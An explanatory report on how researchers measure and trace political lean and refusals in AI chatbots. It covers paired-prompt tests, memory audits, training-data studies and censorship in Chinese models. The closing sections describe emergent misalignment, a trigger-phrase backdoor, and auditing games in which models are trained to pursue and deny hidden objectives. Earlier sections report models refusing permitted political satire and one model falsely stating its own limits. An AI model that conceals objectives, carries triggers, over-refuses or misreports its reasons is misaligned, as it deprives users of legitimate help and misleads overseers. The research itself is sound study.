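An open-ended test lets the model answer normally, which makes the answers realistic but hard to score. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use other models as judges. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. Four models scored the articles for neutrality along nine dimensions of ideology.

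Grok was one of the four judges. A judge with a political lean may well rate articles that share its lean as neutral, and a judge from the same company as the writer is more likely to apply similar standards of fairness. Using several judges helps if their errors differ, but much less if they were all trained on similar text.

*ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of short answers to political questions. OpenAI's model gave one-sided answers that leaned left 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in over 90% of its answers. A short answer leaves little room for a counterargument, so this test probably finds more one-sidedness than a test of long answers would. But Gemini usually gave both sides despite the length limit, which suggests that the limit doesn't fully explain the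 one-sided answers from OpenAI's model.

### One paired prompt, from wording to score

Paired prompts can measure political lean without defining the political centre. The tester makes the same request from two opposing political viewpoints and checks whether the model treats both alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

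eWeek's *Anthropic* illustrates the method with the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. One prompt asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. Suppose that the first request gets three detailed paragraphs, and the second gets four bullet points and a remark that many experts would disagree.

A grader model then reads both answers. For the main criterion, even-handedness, it compares their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades by token probability. The evaluation compares the probability the grader gives to a verdict with a threshold to decide whether the pair passes. If the grader gives "even-handed" a probability of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5 (both numbers are invented),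 the pair fails.

The grader also checks for opposing perspectives and refusals. Only the bullet-point answer acknowledges another view, and neither answer is a refusal. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs that pass, so failing this pair would lower a model's score by about 0.07 percentage points.

Anthropic reported these results in November 2025:

| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
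|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Its own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

A score of 94% leaves roughly 80 failed pairs, but it doesn't show which side got the worse answers. A model that gave conservatives the worse answer in all 80 would score the same as one whose failures were split evenly between conservatives and liberals. Only the first has a lean, so measuring lean with this test requires counting the failures by side.

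The choice of grader also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on the even-handedness of 92% of individual pairs, and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Anthropic rightly takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people, but consistent graders can share a mistake. The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

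### Tests that companies set for themselves

Anthropic has since reported higher scores. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot looked for the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error behind the 99% figure, but found none of them in the material it consulted.

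The site also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own. A judge from outside Anthropic rated the answers even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is mildly reassuring, but even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, and the site's test was designed differently from Anthropic's.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes another approach. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, with five wordings for each: liberal and conservative versions in charged and neutral language, and one with no slant. On border policy, for example, the charged liberal question calls border enforcement racist, and the charged conservative one calls migration an invasion. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias:

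- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o's bias score was 0.107 at worst and o3's was 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. The evaluation left out web search, which supplies much of what a chatbot tells people about current politics.

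OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and homework. If one response in a hundred were political, the same figure would allow for bias in up to 1% of political responses. The Washington Post's 80% is a share of short answers to political questions, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

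In both evaluations, the company whose models were being tested wrote the questions, defined bias, chose the grader and trained its models towards that definition. OpenAI developed its grading instructions using reference answers it had written to illustrate its own rules for model behaviour. Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct Claude to show the behaviours it was measuring, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference and that it couldn't keep every factor equal.

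The companies also had reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its evaluation as the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI".

The scores may still be accurate. Two competitors beat Claude on Anthropic's own test, and Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so others could rerun the test. But a high score mostly shows that a company has met its own definition of fairness, and outsiders may reasonably prefer a different one.

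### Ratings by users of different parties

Another way to choose a standard is to ask the people who read the answers. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions, and collected more than 180,000 ratings. The respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left.

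Perceived slant depends partly on the reader. A Republican may see a left-wing slant in an answer that a Democrat finds obviously true, and either may see slant in a true statement they dislike. Many Democrats also saw the models as leaning left, which is the more persuasive part of the result because they had the least reason to notice it.

The researchers then prompted the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, respondents saw less slant, and Republicans became more interested in using the models. A single instruction can therefore change how partisan a model seems, at least for models from early 2025. The study can't show whether the more ambivalent answers were better informed.

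### Princeton's audit of real accounts

These tests all treat the model as the same for every user, but ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations. Researchers first studied this with invented users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, created two political personas and a neutral one to test ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. An MIT study covered by Fortune (2025) found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" tended to sway models' answers to election questions.

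Real users rarely introduce themselves the way simulated personas do. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid personas in *Beyond partisan leaning*, warning that they may introduce artificial framing effects. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit in which Princeton researchers instead used real people's accounts. The audit ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, the last days before the US midterms.

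The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers didn't share this information with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's account. The questions covered where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, how tariffs had affected the country, local election news, and whom to vote for given the issue the user cared about most.

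The extension ran each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Both received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which were generated with memory on.

The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. Write P for the rating of an answer with memory on, and T₁ and T₂ for the two answers with memory off. The effect of memory on the size of the slant gap is then

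average gap between P and T − average gap between T₁ and T₂

This was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The measure does not capture direction, so the researchers also checked which way the answers moved. With memory on, the answers shifted by an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05).

There is strong evidence that memory changes the slant, but weaker evidence that it favours the user's side. If the p-value is just below 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

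Two of the study's examples show shifts much larger than the average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and one rated 0 with it on. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with it on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. The second shift was about 30 times the average effect, so it is a poor guide to what most participants saw. The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on.

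The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasise. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, though answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often (quoted in Tameez, 2026, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*). The slant changed most for questions about news.

The audit isolates one component by switching memory on and off within the same account, which few outside tests of a commercial chatbot can do. But even with memory off, a model often receives the user's name and approximate location, so the "off" answers may already be slightly personalised. The 160 participants also had to be willing to install a research extension, so they may use ChatGPT differently from other people.

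The audit shows how an average can hide a political lean. If ChatGPT moves Democrats' answers a little to the left and Republicans' answers equally far to the right, the average over both groups doesn't change. An API test with no user history would miss the effect. The result is also a reason for caution about inferring intent, because a feature meant to make answers more relevant could produce this pattern without anyone at OpenAI wanting to flatter partisans.

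### A preference for whatever already exists

Some apparent political leans may instead reflect a preference for the status quo. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo asked chatbots about policies that would set back progress on climate change somewhat. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a political staffer who asks whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would lose 1% of the turbines' emissions savings. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the staffer instead asked whether to repeal an existing pause, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

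The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, presenting each policy once as new and once as existing. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers. They advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% when it was new. The odds of a go-ahead were on average 7.5 times higher for existing policies.

This habit can easily look like a partisan lean. Suppose a chatbot supports existing environmental rules 70% of the time and proposed ones 34% of the time. On a 20-question test with 15 existing rules and 5 proposals, it will support 61% of them on average. With 5 existing rules and 15 proposals, it will support 43%. A tester using the first version would report that the chatbot leans green, and a tester using the second would report the opposite about the same chatbot.

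The result could also flip between countries, or after a new government passes the proposals. Testers can guard against this by asking about every policy both as a proposal and as existing law. This chatbot would then support 52% of the policies, whichever ones were already law.

The Waterloo study attributes only 6.2% of the variation in answers to which chatbot was responding, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. A habit shared this widely across companies' models is weak evidence that any one company steered its own. The study found no strong sign of the habit in advice about recipes or home heating.

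### What counts as neutral

Even a perfect measure of political lean depends on a definition of neutrality. One definition is the midpoint of public opinion, another is equal treatment of the competing sides, and a third is accuracy. The same answer can be neutral under one definition and biased under another.

Suppose a user in an invented US state asks about its voter ID law, and the chatbot replies: "Opponents say the law keeps thousands of people from voting, and supporters say it prevents widespread fraud. Both sides make serious points." Suppose also that 75% of the state's voters support the law, and that careful studies have found no measurable effect on turnout or fraud.

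| Standard | What the scorer compares the answer with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of opinion | The typical voter, who supports the law | Leans left |
| Equal treatment | The space and respect each side gets | Neutral |
| Accuracy | The studies | Misleading about both effects |

The midpoint of public opinion is measurable and has some democratic appeal, but it changes over time and differs between countries. Using it as the standard would also penalise a model for stating an unpopular fact. A standard of equal treatment doesn't require the tester to know who is right, but someone still has to decide which views deserve equal treatment. It can also reward false balance, as it does here.

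Judging answers by accuracy avoids that problem for factual claims, but it can't settle whether a small risk of fraud justifies a small burden on voters. An answer can also be slanted by its choice of facts even if every sentence is accurate, and the Princeton researchers think most of the slant came from emphasis.

Companies mix the standards. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, so the company has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate and to give multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but its headline score measures equal treatment. Anthropic also states that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

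For someone inferring intent, the developer's intended standard matters as much as the score. If a company trains a model to treat both sides equally, the voter ID answer is what it wanted, but a critic who measures from the midpoint of opinion will report a left-wing lean. That measurement may be correct, but it wouldn't show that anyone at the company set out to favour the left.

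## Tracing a lean or a refusal to its source

A chatbot may have learned its political tilt from web pages, from the people who rated its answers, or from training that had nothing to do with politics. Someone may also have written the tilt into the system prompt. xAI, for example, has edited Grok's system prompt more than once to change how Grok answers. To find the source, researchers mostly compare versions of models whose weights or training data are public.

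### Before and after post-training

A base model has gone through pretraining only, so if a chat model has a lean that its base model lacks, the pretraining text can't fully explain that lean.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and most of the tests placed them left of centre. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the centre, but random answers would have too, and the base models' answers weren't much better than random. Those models had learned to continue text, not to answer questions, and 42% of their responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. Rozado called the base results inconclusive and warned readers not to take the study as evidence that companies deliberately put political preferences into their models. A follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*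 (Rozado, 2025), again found base models near the centre on political tests, but found a very mild left lean with three other methods.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, got around the incoherent answers by reading the probabilities the model gave to two answer letters instead of having it write text. They described a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. They also swapped the order of the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably, since a model with a real preference should give opposite answers to the two questions. The score is the log of the odds in China's favour, so 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

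They tested seven pairs of base and chat models, four of them Chinese:

| Model | Maker | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1. The three Western models all moved against China, so six of the seven models moved in the direction one would guess from the maker's country. That count alone is weak evidence, because seven coin tosses give a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives p = 0.032. The six include GLM, although Bladon and Bent suspect that its "base" model had already seen some instruction data.

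The comparison rules out pretraining text alone as the reason Qwen took China's side, since the base model was trained on the same text. The researchers also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen preferred the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and favoured "Bretherland" least, so memorised facts about real countries can't fully explain the preference either.

It's less clear how much of this reaches users. When the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen sided with China barely more often than against it. Bladon and Bent also can't tell whether the preferences were a deliberate target or a side effect of training for helpfulness or harmlessness. The base models may even have already had preferences that the multiple-choice format didn't bring out.

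*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked a wide range of biases, not specifically political ones, through each published training stage of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After pretraining, a bias was measured in 17.8% of cases. The share rose to 35.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

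A test can also miss tendencies that post-training did not remove. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which extra preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. A model may learn the acceptable answer to a question that looks like a test while its other answers stay the same.

### The lean of the training text

If the training text is public, researchers can measure its political leaning directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew large samples from the text behind three open model families and had two language models label the documents left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They chose families whose training data don't overlap, so one unusual corpus couldn't produce the whole result.

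| Text | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Fine-tuning OLMo 3 | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 4.46 |

Most documents weren't political. About 5.4% of the pretraining text leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training text. The classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher.

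The researchers then compared the text with the models on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, the text's stance was

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

Each model's stances were measured with 239 policy statements, each put to the model in 72 versions, with 30 answers sampled per version. The stances of the models and the text correlated at 0.88 on average. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, which counts against the idea that a left lean appears only in post-training.

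The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because each figure rests on eight issues. The pretraining corpora also agree almost perfectly with one another (0.96 on average), so a model's stances would correlate strongly with nearly any of them, including those it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues state that their result is not causal. Testing for a causal effect would require changing the balance of the training text, retraining the model and measuring its stances again.

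This is compatible with Bladon and Bent because the two studies measure different things. A model could pick up a mild view on childcare from the web and acquire a preference between countries later. Even on policy issues, OLMo's post-training text is more lopsided than its earlier training text, and developers assemble post-training data most carefully. That ties the lean more closely to a developer's decision, though developers can choose a set of example answers without choosing its politics. Among roughly 145,000 sampled fine-tuning documents, 3,289 leaned left and 523 leaned right, and a team checking them for quality could easily have missed the imbalance.

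### Training for truth

Many people suspect that a model's political lean comes from the raters who compare its answers. If most of those raters are on the left, their preferences could pass into the model through the reward model, a program that learns from their comparisons to score answers and then guides the rest of training.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, first tested three public reward models trained on human ratings. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics. The researchers then trained new reward models without raters, teaching them only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts about science, well-known entities and everyday life, and three model sizes. Of the 12 combinations, 11 still favoured the left-leaning statements.

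The raters' taste can't explain that result, because these models weren't trained on any ratings. Fulay and colleagues also tested two other explanations. They removed the political content, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean persisted. They then trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words, to test whether false statements and conservative ones merely shared a style. Style may explain the lean for one dataset, which language models had written, but it doesn't fit the other three.

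They left open the source of the lean, which was strong on climate, energy and labour unions but reversed on taxes. The base models may have learned during pretraining that certain political claims tend to appear alongside established facts. Another possible source is GPT-3.5, which wrote all 13,855 pairs of political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound better.

These models were small even for 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The experiment still matters for inferring intent because it shows how a company could aim only for accuracy and end up with a model that leans politically.

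Newer work narrows down which part of the preference data matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models for a preference for harmless options. In the chat version, the preference stayed flat until preference training and then jumped. In the reasoning version, which went through the same kinds of training, it stayed near its starting value throughout. The chat version had learned from comparisons of how an assistant behaves, and the reasoning version from comparisons of strong and weak reasoning. The difference in results is therefore likely due to the content of the comparisons rather than the training method. A similar experiment on political lean would be useful.

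### The same question in another language

An outsider with only a chat window can ask the same question in different languages. The weights stay the same, so if the answer changes, the model doesn't have one fixed position that a developer could have set.

The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by scholars at American universities, published in Nature in May 2026. When they asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that the country isn't generally considered one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines "democracy". OpenAI presumably didn't intend the Chinese answer to be more favorable to Beijing. The researchers attribute the pattern to government influence over the text available in some languages. They found no evidence that governments had intentionally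 tried to influence chatbots, though they expect some will.

Bladon and Bent found that prompt language had the largest effect on views of France in Mistral, the one French model in their study. It disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45). But in English the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so the English score reflects a small part of its behaviour. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China. The base models also moved that way, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.66), so the language effect can't be clearly attributed to post-training. Translation is another possible cause, since Claude translated the scenarios and may have changed their tone.

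### Do models reflect their creators' ideology?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from several regions. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, from Edward Snowden to Soviet leaders, in up to six languages, without hinting that politics was the subject. In a new conversation, they gave the same model its description and asked it to judge how positive the writer was about the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than a political quiz.

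Chinese models prompted in Chinese were relatively favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and to Chinese human rights activists. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values.

The title claims more than Buyl and colleagues measured. They tested models and sorted them by company and country, but did not measure what any creator believes. They also write that they did not aim to identify the causes of the differences, and their discussion qualifies the claim with "to some extent". Their comparison of Chinese with American models varies the language as well as the maker, though they find regional differences when they average over languages.

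Some of the details also fit the title badly. On the scale that separates Gemini from Grok, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini. It's hard to see whose ideology would produce that grouping. The models from the four Chinese companies that Bladon and Bent studied didn't behave alike either, and 01.AI's model moved away from China in post-training.

The title would be defensible if it claimed only that models' judgements of political figures vary with the maker's region and the language of the prompt. The study shows that language alone doesn't explain the variation, but at least three other explanations remain. Staff may share a worldview and train it into the model, they may follow local law, or they may buy data and ratings from local suppliers.

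### Political refusals in Chinese models

Refusals in Chinese models are the hardest to trace because they almost certainly have several causes, one of which is publicly documented regulation. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A technical standard of February 2024 told developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95% of a sample. The standard also limited refusals to 5% for questions that a model should answer, including some about China's political system, which gives developers a reason to train in approved answers as well as refusals.

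Before testing, an outsider therefore considers it likely that a Chinese company has steered its model on these subjects. But the law may not be the cause of a particular refusal, because a cautious model would refuse many political requests anyway.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates censorship from general caution. It tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and compared the results with those for other political claims. Ten models treated the two kinds of claim similarly, with drops of less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 cooperated with 83% of the China-critical claims and only 70% of the harmless ones, so its refusals reflect a broad reluctance about politics. The benchmark attributes part of the poor scores of two Chinese companies' models to political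 censorship.

Counting only open refusals may miss much of the effect. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models in two languages. In English, a model that wouldn't help usually refused openly. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A tester who searched for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have recorded many of these as normal answers.

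Another possible cause is a filter on the company's own servers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) largely rules this out for DeepSeek. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta set up, tested DeepSeek's downloadable models on an American cloud service with the additional safety filters turned off. It asked ten models for yes-or-no opinions on leaders and governments. DeepSeek-V3's answers favoured China's leaders and institutions in all 60 cases where it gave an opinion, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 84% of 56. Grok 4 Fast's answers favoured them in 2% of 60. R1's answers favoured Turkey's government only 2% of the time, so it wasn't simply deferential to every restrictive government.

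The remaining possible source is the training. Censors delete pages before any crawler can collect them, and state media fill the gap, so a company with no political aim could train on Chinese web text and still end up with a model that repeats the official version of events. But American companies crawl the same pages, and ChatGPT's answer about democracy suggests that the text affects their models too. Censored text alone should push all models in the same direction when they answer in Chinese. If a Chinese model goes much further than an American one trained on similar amounts of the same text, something else is adding to the effect.

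Qwen's shift after pretraining suggests that post-training is that addition. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where they expect Chinese companies' preferences to be strongest, so the same division of causes may not apply there.

Even confirming that a developer chose to suppress an answer would leave some doubt about why. A company that trains its model to avoid discussing Tiananmen may believe in the policy, or it may just want to keep its licence to operate.

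### American models refuse too

The Oversight Board's main result makes it harder to treat such refusals as a sign of Chinese control. In March 2026, the Board asked the ten models, eight of them from American companies, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about the five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

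Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the widest gaps, refusing 59% of requests about restrictive countries and 16% of those about permissive ones. DeepSeek-V3 refused 35% of the requests about restrictive countries, so Claude, the American model, was more reluctant on this measure. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% for restrictive countries and 0% for permissive ones. The Board's figures for permissive countries need some care, because its text and its Taiwan breakdown are inconsistent for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 models.

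The Associated Press reported that Claude would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it couldn't make such material about any political leader, which was untrue. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour.

The Board sent its requests from Australia, and no law obliges an American company to shield the Thai king from criticism by a user there. The refusals may come from concern for the user. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. A company might reasonably train a model to be careful with people who could be imprisoned for a flyer, and the model might then apply that caution to a user in Australia. The model may also have learned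 from its training text to associate certain names with danger and illegality. Or the company may want to avoid trouble in a market where it hopes to do business.

The results for Taiwan help a little in narrowing down the cause. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. If the model were following local law, it should have refused requests about Taiwan and Japan at similar rates. A learned association between Taiwan and political sensitivity fits the results better, though a deliberate rule about disputed territories would also fit them. The Board tested only outputs and says it cannot determine the cause.

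### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on tests in which it asked DeepSeek-R1 for computer code and added details irrelevant to the programming, such as who the customer was. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request contained no politically sensitive details, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases.

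The design shows that the wording of the request matters, because the task stayed the same. But CrowdStrike tried many such details, and the most striking results from a large set tend to overstate the real effect. The company thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values might have accidentally made its code less secure, as a case of emergent misalignment.

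Emergent misalignment happens when narrow training changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained no politics or philosophy. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

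They then trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model stayed well behaved, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The most likely explanation is that the first model learned to act like an assistant that would secretly harm a user. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its other bad behaviour was then mostly limited to prompts containing that phrase.

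CrowdStrike suggests an effect in the opposite direction, from politics to code. If DeepSeek trained the model to respond negatively to Tibet and Falun Gong, mentioning them might make it less helpful in general, including at writing code. Nobody has shown that this happened. One could test it by giving a clean copy of a similar model only the political training and then measuring the quality of its code.

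Deliberate sabotage and an accident of this kind would produce the same flawed programs. Emergent misalignment makes an accident much more plausible than it would have seemed before 2025, so the flaws are weaker evidence of sabotage. The company would still bear some blame for an accident, because on CrowdStrike's account someone chose the political training and customers receive the insecure code.

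### Slant from retrieved pages

A chatbot that searches the web can also give slanted answers because of what it finds. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions and checked whether they cited any of 12 sites that look like local newspapers but have political backing, six on each side. In Alaska, for example, a Republican-aligned group runs The Alaska Navigator, and American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent.

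Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the smaller differences between them could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard built its questions around the 12 sites, and answers to ordinary election questions may well cite them less often. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

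The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard points out that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, which could explain the gap. If they published about three times as many relevant articles, a search tool with no political preference would cite them about three times as often. A tester who scored only the text might instead conclude that the developers had built left-leaning models.

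In that case the political purpose is that of the publishers, who disguised campaign material as local news. The developer is responsible for choosing a search tool and deciding whether to screen or label its sources. A tester can check how much of a slant comes from retrieval by asking the same questions with search turned off, or by giving the model a fixed set of pages and changing only the partisan ones.

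## Experiments with deliberately planted behaviour

Outsiders who trace a chatbot's slant to its training or its search results seldom learn whether they were right, because only the company knows. Researchers get around this by training a behaviour into a model themselves and challenging auditors to find it. The researchers know what they planted and why, so they can check the auditors' conclusions.

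### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave in some unusual way, and usually also trains it to deny this when asked. The group compares the altered model with the original to confirm that it learned the behaviour. The auditors then get the altered model, a set of permitted tools and limited time. They know that something may be hidden, but not what it is. A referee checks their conclusions against the first group's records.

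Auditors can miss a planted behaviour or report one that isn't there. An auditing game can measure false accusations only if some of its models have no planted behaviour. Suppose a researcher gives an auditor ten shopping assistants, five of which were trained to favour Norvane kettles. An auditor who accuses all ten catches every altered assistant but also accuses the five unaltered ones, so the accusations are useless for telling the two groups apart. The same auditor would have got a perfect score if the researcher had included only the five altered assistants.

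In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a model that reward models give higher scores to responses with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. These claims were fictional, but the model learned to produce the features. It also produced some that its training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have picked up a general aim of scoring well with reward models rather than a single habit. The researchers then trained it to conceal that aim.

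Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three could query the model and examine its weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find the aim.

The fourth team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may just have been less skilled or less lucky. But the task is hard from outside, because someone who asks for a vegetable soup recipe and finds chocolate in it has no particular reason to connect this with a strange habit in the model's code. Asking the model directly doesn't help much either. Lamerton and Roger, whose experiment borrowed several techniques from this one, report that direct questioning had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

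### AuditBench

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them run thousands of audits. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only with certain topics or users. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

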